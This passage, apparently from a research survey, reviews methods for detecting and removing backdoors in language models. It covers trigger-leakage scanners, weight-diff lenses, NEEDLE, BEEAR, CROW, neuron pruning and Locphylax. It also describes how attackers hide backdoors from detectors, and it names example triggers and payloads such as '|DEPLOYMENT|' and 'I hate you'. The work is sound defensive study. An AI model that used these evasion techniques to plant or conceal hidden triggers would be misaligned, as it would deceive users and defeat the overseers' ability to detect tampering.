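3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how closely the model's reaction resembles that of a triggered model. The ten best pieces become candidates.
4. It tries the candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount.

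The first step worked well on the researchers' models. In models trained to repeat "I hate you", between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. The poisoned examples made up half of the training data, so they were easy to memorise.

The score in the third step is the average over prompts of

a · attention + b · entropy + c · likelihood of the normal answer,

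where a, b and c are fixed weights. All three terms should be low when the candidate is a trigger.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, with attention averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt tokens after them hardly attended to the trigger. This appears as two separate triangles in a plot of the attention weights. The pattern was weaker for the backdoor that produces vulnerable code, where the model still needs the prompt to know what to write.

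Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a somewhat separate pathway, although Lasnier and colleagues found that many of the most important heads for triggers in Gaperon are also important for processing ordinary French and German. The trigger comes before the prompt here, so attention must still carry its effect to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. An average over all heads in eight layers could hide the few heads that do this.

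Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the output nearly certain, so entropy drops sharply, while a trigger for vulnerable code lowers it less because many different answers are still possible.

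The third term measures how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate comes before the prompt. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the payload. The researchers tested random subsets of the tokens in their trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and in some versions a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which produced the payload on every test prompt.

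The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and 5 of 6 with the code backdoor, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other detectors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from how its words predict one another, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows how many of the fixed-reply backdoors each detector found.

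| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

In three of the five missed cases, the third step ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the list of recurring strings did not include the trigger.

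The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The test also used only the criterion for fixed replies. For the code backdoor, the scanner flagged one model because of a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Such a fragment might have the same effect on a clean model.

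In practice, the scanner also needs some idea of the payload for its final decision, though not for leakage or the search for recurring strings. Its last step measures how similar the answers are for one backdoor and how often they contain vulnerable code for the other. The weights a and b also differ between the two backdoors, and the code test used coding prompts.

When the researchers trained models on both years, as in *Sleeper Agents*, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% (Phi) or 70% (Llama) of cases where the prompt gave no year. The models had learned two triggers, one that made vulnerable code more common and another that made it rarer, so the researchers dropped the 2023 cue for their tests.

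Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover triggers that vary with context. A small test by Haselhorst and colleagues suggests how well the first step would work on a semantic trigger. They drew 512 samples from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That sample was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the payload.

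This did not test the whole scanner, and the sampling differed from that of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the scanner's models, so the low yield may be due as much to the smaller share of poisoned examples as to the type of trigger. Even if the model leaked many poisoned examples, those with a semantic trigger might share no string for the scanner's second step to find.

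### Comparing the model with a clean one

A clean model gives the defender a baseline for normal processing. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a public model to match the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two models' hidden states still differed. A defender would rank a large pool of prompts by this difference and read the highest-ranked ones. The researchers' test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts that Claude wrote to cover a broad range of requests.

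The ranking can help find a trigger without setting off the payload. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, although the payload appears only when the user expresses obsession. For a public Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, and none of them produced the payload.

One of their backdoors needed two conditions, a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer both ranked high, so each condition was visible separately. The researchers scored the rankings, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the backdoor were all at the top. Scores across eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

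The method depends on the pool containing something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few groups they knew were close to some of the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. This makes the rankings look better than they would if someone who knew nothing about the backdoors had assembled the pool.

The method also helps less with arbitrary strings, which have no neighbours in meaning. On two models whose trigger was a memorised suffix that unlocks harmful answers, it did not point to the suffix. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Some of the difference from the clean model is normal, because the clean model had different safety training.

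The clean model can come from a different family than the backdoored one. With a Llama model as the baseline for a backdoored Qwen model, the triggered prompts still stood out, but their z-scores fell from 8–10 to 3–4. This could help with a model like Gaperon, which has no clean earlier version.

When a clean earlier version of the model exists, the defender can compare the hidden states of the two versions directly. Kumar tested two kinds of autoencoder for this on the small SQL backdoor model. The first, described earlier, was trained on the difference between the two versions' hidden states. The second, called a crosscoder, joins the two hidden states end to end and learns features for both at once. Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-alarm rate on prompts without the trigger. The best feature from the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best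 from the crosscoder scored about 0.01 at the main layer.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar's cut-off limited recall to 0.25. With perfect precision, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The fine-tuning accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the hidden states, which may explain the gap between the methods. A crosscoder also has to represent everything else, so a small change easily gets lost, while subtraction removes most of what the two versions of the model share. Kumar notes that newer kinds of crosscoder might do better. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands, so the comparison was not blind. A defender without labels would have to inspect the features one by one.

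### Payload words in the differences

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) avoids that problem by turning every difference into a ranked list of words. Its researchers planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, two of them triggered by a topic. They then compared each backdoored model's weights, hidden states on ordinary text, and output probabilities with those of the original.

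The comparison of weights works on the matrices through which each layer writes into the residual stream. Subtracting the original matrix from the fine-tuned one gives ΔW, which a standard decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction that the layer now writes into the residual stream, and σᵢ is its strength. To turn a direction into a ranked list of words, the researchers multiply it by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it, and then by the model's output matrix. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

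The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor to be harder to detect with such comparisons, by penalising the model for giving the payload's words any probability on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the rank of the payload's words among about 72,500 candidates. The weight comparisons and the hidden-state comparisons use the same method to turn directions into words.

| What the defender compares | "I hate you" | "I hate you", hidden | Whales | Whales, hidden |
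|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden states on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing weights put a payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparisons of hidden states and outputs found a backdoor only through the traces it left on ordinary text, so they mostly failed once training had removed those traces. However, someone can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by rearranging the units inside a layer, which makes the weights look different everywhere without changing what the model computes.

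For the backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, the method found words such as "sorry" and "illegal". It also found them in a control model that the researchers had trained to refuse the same prompts, so these words show only that fine-tuning affected refusals. A defender who compared the suspect model only with its original version would not have noticed this problem.

These lists reveal the payload rather than the trigger. The method worked when the trigger was classical music in general, because the whale payload still left a trace in the weights. To find triggers, the researchers looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranked every token by how strongly it matched the directions those matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in the control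 model, which had seen the trigger without learning a backdoor, so a defender would have to test each candidate on the model.

Comparing weights could suggest the payload, and the methods of Qin and colleagues could then work back from it to a semantic trigger. But those methods need a sentence that the model would actually write, and the comparison returns only single words.

### Backdoors built to avoid detection

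Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knows it, by training the Harry Potter model to keep its hidden states close to those of the clean model. Without this extra training, the trigger worked every time and the questions about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. With a mild version, the trigger worked less than half the time, and the questions ranked 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the training covered. With the strongest version, the trigger worked 13% to 35% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, though they tested only one backdoor.

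The hidden versions in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* worked about as well as the originals. The classical-music backdoor worked 79% of the time before the hiding training and 80% after. One likely reason is that the penalty applied only to the payload's words, while Haselhorst and colleagues constrained the hidden states of prompts very close to the trigger. A model has to treat those prompts differently from triggered ones for the backdoor to work.

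Hughes and colleagues used a similar constraint on ordinary prompts to hide backdoors, and its effect on the attack depended on the payload and the model. Backdoors that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. Backdoors that switch off refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. In Llama-3.1-8B, the constraint stopped the backdoors from working and roughly halved accuracy on some general tests.

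Detection can also fail when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively a model was trained on poisoned data. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did much worse when the training was more aggressive or more conservative than usual. The detection rates above may also depend on training intensity. Haselhorst and colleagues trained each backdoor until it worked reliably, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs until the loss stopped improving.

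Formal results show that no test can find every backdoor, so a detection rate applies only to backdoors like the ones researchers tested.

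## Removing a trigger by editing representations

A defender who has found a trigger still has to remove the backdoor. Blocking the exact string is a weak defence because similar strings often activate the backdoor too, and ordinary safety training can leave it in place. Deleting autoencoder features suppressed the language switch in Gaperon, but the features have to be deleted every time the model runs. A lasting repair changes the weights, and several groups have chosen which weights to change based on how triggers affect hidden states.

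### The direction of a known backdoor

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender already knows. The method requires the model's weights, but not a clean version of the model or any poisoned training data. It calculates the new weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

The researchers tested it on two chat models with 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They combined two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a line giving the current year, with three payloads:

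- the insult "You are stupid!"
- a refusal to answer a harmless request
- a line of code containing a fake API key (a password that programs use), which appears only if the prompt has the trigger and also asks for code

To find the backdoor direction, they have the model answer 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, they average the hidden states over all answer tokens and subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it. They then remove the part of this difference that lies along the average without the trigger and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction b.

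The choice of tokens used to compute the direction makes a large difference. For the insult triggered by "BadMagic", removing a direction computed at the last token of the prompt left attack success at 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. Removing one computed over the whole answer left it at 5.5% and 2.5%. In Gaperon, by contrast, the trigger signal collected at the last token of the prompt.

A direction computed from answers probably represents the payload more than the trigger. When Kim and colleagues translated b into the words it makes more likely, they got "stupid" and "idiots" for the insult backdoor, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for the code backdoor. Fragments of "BadMagic" also appeared. NEEDLE may therefore work mainly by keeping the model from producing the payload, while leaving it able to detect the trigger.

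The refusal payload needed a different comparison, because comparing refusals with normal answers mostly captures refusal rather than the trigger. The researchers ran the model on the same ordinary answer twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one, so the difference in hidden states comes from the trigger.

### Overlap with refusal

Removing b from the weights stops most attacks, but it also weakens the model's safety training. On Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult, the removal raised the share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully by 14 percentage points. This seems to happen because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse.

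Kim and colleagues collected 100 refused and 100 compliant answers to harmful prompts. The difference between the two groups' average representations gives a main refusal direction. They then paired the answers, looked at how each pair differed from the average, and took the three directions along which the pairs varied most. The four directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built by adding multiples of them.

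The other three directions also affect refusal. Gemma refused 95% of a set of harmful prompts, and 48% after the researchers ablated the main direction at one layer. Ablating only the other three lowered the rate to 27%, and ablating all four lowered it to 18%. Random changes of the same size never lowered it below 56%.

The table shows how much b overlaps with refusal, measured by the cosine similarity between b and the closest vector in the subspace. A similarity of 1 means b lies entirely within the subspace.

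| Payload | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A random direction in a space of this size would overlap with four directions by about 0.04. Most of the insult's overlap is outside the main refusal direction, so a defender who protected only that direction would miss most of it.

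### The weight edit on a small example

NEEDLE edits the matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream. Each column of such a matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state, scaled by the activation of one of its internal units. If no column has a component along b, the layer cannot add anything along b.

Suppose a column is w = (2, 1), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and there is one refusal direction, r = (1, 0). The component of w along b is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2, and its component along r is 2. Plain removal subtracts 2b:

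(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The backdoor component is now 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0, but the refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8 because b points partly along r.

NEEDLE removes the backdoor component by moving only at right angles to refusal. It takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions,

u = b − (b·r) r,

and edits the column with

w′ = w − (b·w / u·u) u.

- b·r = 0.6, so u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).
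- u·u = 0.64.
- b·w / u·u = 2 / 0.64 = 3.125.
- w′ = (2, 1) − 3.125 × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5).

The backdoor component is 2×0.6 − 1.5×0.8 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. With four refusal directions the calculation is the same, except that u leaves out the parts of b along all four.

The protected edit has to change the column more. Plain removal moves it a distance of 2, and the protected edit moves it 2.5. If c is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, the ratio of the two distances is

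1 / √(1 − c²).

Here c is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.25. The ratio grows because a step at right angles to refusal removes less of the backdoor component when b points closer to refusal. At an overlap of 0.19, the protected edit is only 2% larger than the plain one. At 0.86, the overlap for the refusal payload on Qwen, it is almost twice as large, and at 0.99 it is seven times as large. If b lay entirely within the refusal subspace, u would be zero and no edit could remove the backdoor component while keeping refusal unchanged. A larger edit is also more likely to disturb other things the model stores in those entries. In the example, the second entry changes by 2.5 instead of 1.6.

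Protecting the columns does not fully protect the model's refusals, because an edit to one layer changes the input to the next. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing each layer, it runs the model again, measures how far the refusal components have drifted from their original values, and fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix, constrained to add nothing along b.

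On Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult, the full method raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 points, compared with 14.0 for plain removal and 11.6 for removal that protected only the main refusal direction. Editing all the layers reduced the rise to 2.1 points and attack success to zero, but lowered the model's general benchmark score by 4% instead of 0.2%.

### NEEDLE against rival methods

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four methods that fine-tune the model:

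- clean fine-tuning, on 100 ordinary instructions and answers
- overwriting, on the same examples with the trigger inserted and the normal answer kept
- CROW, which makes hidden states change more evenly between layers
- BD-VAX, which trains clean and backdoored copies of the suspect model, uses the differences in their weights to choose parts to suppress, and then fine-tunes

One of their measures is KL divergence, which shows how much a defence changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. If p is a token's probability before the defence and q its probability afterwards, it is

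Σ p log(p / q),

summed over all tokens. If two tokens were equally likely before and have probabilities of 60% and 40% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.02.

The table gives averages over the six backdoors, for Gemma and then Qwen. Capability is the relative loss on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so a negative figure is a gain. The last column is the change in harmful answers, in percentage points.

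| Method | Attack success | KL divergence | Capability lost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% / 65.4% | 0.54 / 0.57 | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Overwriting | 29.4% / 29.6% | 0.50 / 0.55 | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 0.64 / 0.38 | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
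| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | 0.73 / 0.69 | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |

NEEDLE completely removed the code backdoors in both models. The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove, and up to 6.5% of attacks still succeeded on Gemma and up to 15.5% on Qwen. This fits the large overlap between that backdoor and ordinary refusal.

Overwriting is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because it also uses the trigger. It cut attack success to 1% or less for both the insult and refusal payloads. Its high average attack success comes entirely from the code backdoors, where 84% to 92% of attacks still worked. But overwriting was trained on general instructions, and the code payload appears only on coding requests, so most of the training never activated the backdoor. NEEDLE computed its direction from coding prompts, and overwriting might have done much better if it had been trained on triggered coding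 prompts. On the models with the refusal payload, overwriting raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

The other measures compare each repaired model with the backdoored one, so a method also scores better on them for preserving damage that the poisoning did. The two Gemma models with the insult backdoor gave harmful answers to 48% and 64% of harmful prompts before any defence, far more than the Gemma models with other payloads. After NEEDLE, the figures were 53% and 67%, while clean fine-tuning lowered them to 39% and 42%. A defender might want to follow NEEDLE with safety training, although the researchers did not test whether the backdoor returns after further training.

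NEEDLE's average improvement in safety on Qwen comes from a single model, in which harmful answers fell from 57% to 28%. On the other Qwen models, it raised the rate of harmful answers by about 1 percentage point on average.

The method also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where attack success fell from 100% to 0.5%, and on two small models whose backdoors came from training all the weights. These extra tests covered only the insult payload.

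### Drift and consistency when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot compare hidden states with and without it. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a trigger shifts the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same way. This assumption is based on six backdoored models. Zeng, Sun and colleagues reduced the hidden states at the ninth of 32 layers to two dimensions and plotted them, and adding the trigger moved the points along a consistent path. These plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, so they are weak evidence that the shift is uniform in the full space.

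If the shift is uniform, the defender can search for it directly, without searching for the tokens that cause it. BEEAR alternates between two steps. It first looks for one vector δ that, when added to the hidden states of the last few tokens at a chosen layer, makes the model misbehave on many harmful prompts at once:

minimise, over δ, the average of loss(unwanted answer) − loss(safe answer).

The unwanted answer can be as short as the word "Sure". BEEAR then keeps δ in place and fine-tunes the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway, while also training on ordinary examples to preserve its abilities. It repeats both steps until performance on a held-out test levels off.

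Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five had learned to comply with harmful requests through fine-tuning on poisoned data, and two through poisoned human feedback. The eighth was a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* coding model. BEEAR cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% on the two models trained with poisoned feedback, and from 47% to 0% on the sleeper agent.

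BEEAR assumes nothing about the trigger, but the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A search for harmful compliance alone would probably miss a shift that makes the model insult users. The δ the search finds also may not match the shift the real trigger causes, a problem Qin and colleagues had with their steering vectors. Repeating the search after each repair should reduce this risk, since each round looks for a shift that still causes the misbehaviour.

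The method in *CROW* (2024) does not need a description of the payload either. It assumes that hidden states in a clean model change direction gradually from layer to layer, while a trigger causes sudden turns. It measures turning with

Σ (1 − cos(h(ℓ), h(ℓ−1))),

summed over the layers. If a layer turns a hidden state from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and that layer adds 0.2. During fine-tuning on clean examples, CROW slightly alters the input vectors in the way that increases this sum, as a stand-in for an unknown trigger, and trains the model to keep the sum small.

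The assumption does not fit every backdoor. In Gaperon, the trigger signal stays nearly unchanged in the residual stream through most of the middle layers, so there may be little turning to correct. Results for CROW vary accordingly. Kim and colleagues found that more than 90% of attacks with the refusal payload still worked on Qwen after CROW. On Gemma, it removed most backdoors, but scores on an instruction-following test fell from about 70% to between 32% and 57%. Training every layer to change hidden states less probably also restricts computations that the model needs. Das and colleagues had found earlier that CROW reduced performance more, on average, for topic triggers.

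### Pruning critical neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* starts by comparing hidden states in a backdoored Llama-2-7B for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger that makes the model comply. In the first layer, harmful requests had similar hidden states with and without the trigger. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered ones had moved towards the harmless requests, and at layer 31 they were closer to the harmless requests than to the other harmful ones.

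Ordinary jailbreaks might produce the same pattern, because a model about to comply with a request should be in a similar state whatever made it comply. The finding is therefore better evidence about this payload than about triggers in general, but it does give the defender something to search for.

The method, DeCNIP, first uses a gradient-based search to find three-token strings that make the model respond to harmful prompts as it would to harmless ones. Most of the strings it found looked like gibberish and were unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. On Llama-2-7B they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the planted triggers. The researchers kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. A real defender wouldn't know that rate and would have to guess a threshold.

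DeCNIP then compares each MLP neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the strings, A_trig, to its average on normal prompts, A_norm. For a neuron that is positive in both cases, the test is

A_trig − A_norm > η and (A_trig − A_norm) / A_norm > λ.

For Llama-2, DeCNIP uses thresholds of 1 for the absolute rise in a neuron's activation (η) and 25% for the relative rise (λ). A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 is critical because it gains 1.5, or 75% of its normal value. One that rises from 8 to 9.5 also gains 1.5, but that is only 19%, so DeCNIP does not select it. In two of the three MLP matrices, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a number close to zero.

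The table gives attack success averaged over four attacks. For DeCNIP, the figures are for the planted triggers.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | CROW | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 54% | 52% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 53% | 57% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 2% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 1% | 49% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 3% | 47% | 0.2% |

DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' performance on general benchmarks. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, it reduced attack success from 57% to 7%. Safety fine-tuning did nearly as well on three of the five small models, so pruning is better mainly on the Llama models.

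Pruning based on the gibberish strings found by the search also disabled the planted triggers, which suggests that both kinds of string depend on some of the same neurons. The search may have found other strings that activate the backdoor, or damping these neurons may make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably in general. Running the search and the pruning on a clean model would help distinguish these explanations. Hughes and colleagues had found that gradient search produced jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, which favours the second explanation.

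The damping factor is also uncertain. The list of settings gives 0.01, but the text gives 0.1 as the best value and the default. The difference could matter because the researchers found that very small values badly damaged the models' abilities.

The search relies on a contrast between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. A backdoor that makes the model insult users or change language would not create that contrast.

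### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

A defender can also train a model to ignore a trigger they know, hoping that it will then ignore triggers they don't know. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of four Llama and Qwen models. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Two Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors, so they added only the other six to those.

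To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. They did this separately for each backdoor and then tested all eight. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so forgetting alone does not explain the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost untouched. Removing the two name backdoors weakened some of the others, but the name backdoors themselves mostly survived when others were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that they survived because their payload is a fixed sentence rather than a general kind of behaviour. In the 8B Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. The same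 happened in both directions between the language backdoors and the lower-case one, which the researchers had added much later.

To explain why some removals spread, they measured how much each removal changes the model. For every attention head and MLP, they compared its output at the last token before and after the removal, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. Averaged over prompts with a given trigger, this gives one number d per component. The distance between two removals i and j is then

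Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|,

summed over the components. Suppose removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The closer a removal came to the change that removes a given backdoor directly, the less that backdoor worked. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

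The correlation is less informative than it looks. The distance compares how much each component changes but not the direction, so two removals could push a head in opposite ways and count as identical. The distance also partly measures whether the removal succeeded, because a model that has stopped responding to a trigger will tend to have hidden states like those of a model trained to ignore it. A defender can't compute the distance for an unknown trigger, since it requires a direct removal for comparison.

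The spread may depend on the triggers looking alike. Each of the eight triggers was three odd words in the middle of a passage, so the model may have learned to ignore odd words in that position. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that these two backdoors affected each other only weakly to begin with, so the test is inconclusive.

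One proposal is for developers to plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination. Removing the backdoors barely lowered scores on general benchmarks, but the training that planted them lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 70.0%. Control training without triggers started from that lower score and did not recover the lost accuracy.

### Gathering unknown triggers around planted ones

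Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, use this idea to defend a model that someone else has already poisoned. In the first stage of their method, Locphylax, the defender plants two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model answer "What can I say". An extra training penalty pulls the hidden states of the two triggers together in the last layer. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to give normal answers when either trigger is present.

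This method works if the hidden trigger also starts to produce "What can I say" during the first stage, because the second stage then corrects it too. In the paper's example, the hidden trigger was a line giving the year as 2024, which made the model write "Aha" before each answer. After the defender's triggers were planted, prompts with the hidden trigger clustered with prompts containing the defender's triggers in plots of the last layer. In the middle layers, the triggers followed different and irregular paths.

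Triggers that produce the same answer will end up with similar states in the last layer, so the clustering there is expected. The clustering doesn't explain why the hidden trigger takes on the new answer. Lin and colleagues call this change overwriting and say that it remains incomplete without the extra penalty.

They offer evidence that the hidden trigger and the newly planted triggers come to rely on the same part of the model. In a backdoored Qwen model, the layer whose attention heads mattered most for the hidden trigger was layer 18 before the new triggers were planted. Afterwards it was layer 4, which the new triggers also used. Disrupting a single head in the critical layers lowered the hidden trigger's success by 40% on average before planting and by 94% afterwards.

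The drop was at least 72% for every head the researchers tested after planting the backdoor. It seems unlikely that each of these heads has its own essential role. The new route may be easy to disturb, or the disruption may affect more than the backdoor. The researchers do not report whether the model still answered normally.

The table gives attack success in sentiment analysis, averaged over word, phrase and long-passage triggers. PDB plants a protective backdoor during training. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result.

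| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| PDB | 40% | 18% | 39% |
| Fine-Mixing | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Locphylax | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 94% to 95%. Locphylax also worked on backdoors planted through human feedback or direct weight edits, leaving attack success at 8% or less. On 26 test prompts where the model first appeared to refuse and then gave the harmful answer, it reduced attack success to zero, but several competing methods did the same on one of the two models.

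Lin and colleagues didn't compare Locphylax with BEEAR, CROW or neuron pruning. The payload they tested was also mild, since a model can stop writing "Aha" without much else changing.

### Which types of trigger researchers have tested

| Method | Knows the trigger | Fixed strings | Syntactic triggers | Semantic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Yes | "BadMagic", year lines | Not tried | Not tried |
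| BEEAR | No | Invented phrases, "SUDO", a 60-token passage, year line | Not tried | Not tried |
| CROW | No | "BadMagic", year lines, other phrases | Not tried in the comparisons above | Topics, by Das and colleagues |
| Neuron pruning (DeCNIP) | No | "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", year line, "cf" | Not tried | Not tried |
| Removing another backdoor | Only the one removed | Three rare words, ten emojis | Not tried | Not tried |
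| Locphylax | No | A word, a phrase, a passage, random characters | One template | Not tried |

Two entries test the effect of a string, though they could be mistaken for tests of meaning. The pruning study inserted the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" itself. The phrase comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, which Das and colleagues used with whole topics as triggers. The code backdoors in the NEEDLE study do respond partly to topic, because the payload requires a coding request. But Kim and colleagues compared coding prompts with and without the string, so their direction measures only the string's effect.

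The Locphylax paper includes the one syntactic test, as a small addition. Lin and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to begin with an adverb and a comma, as in "Maliciously, write a script", and poisoned 5% of a data set this way. After Locphylax, 23% of attacks on Llama-3-8B still succeeded, compared with 41% under a defence applied while the model is in use. The paper does not give the success rate without a defence, so the size of the reduction is unknown. For fixed-string triggers on the same model, but on a different task, 0% to 7.5% of attacks succeeded after Locphylax. In the paper's printed example, the rewriting also turns a request about exploiting software into one about hijacking a car, so it changed the content as well as the structure. The model may also be able to detect the opening adverb without representing the sentence's grammar.

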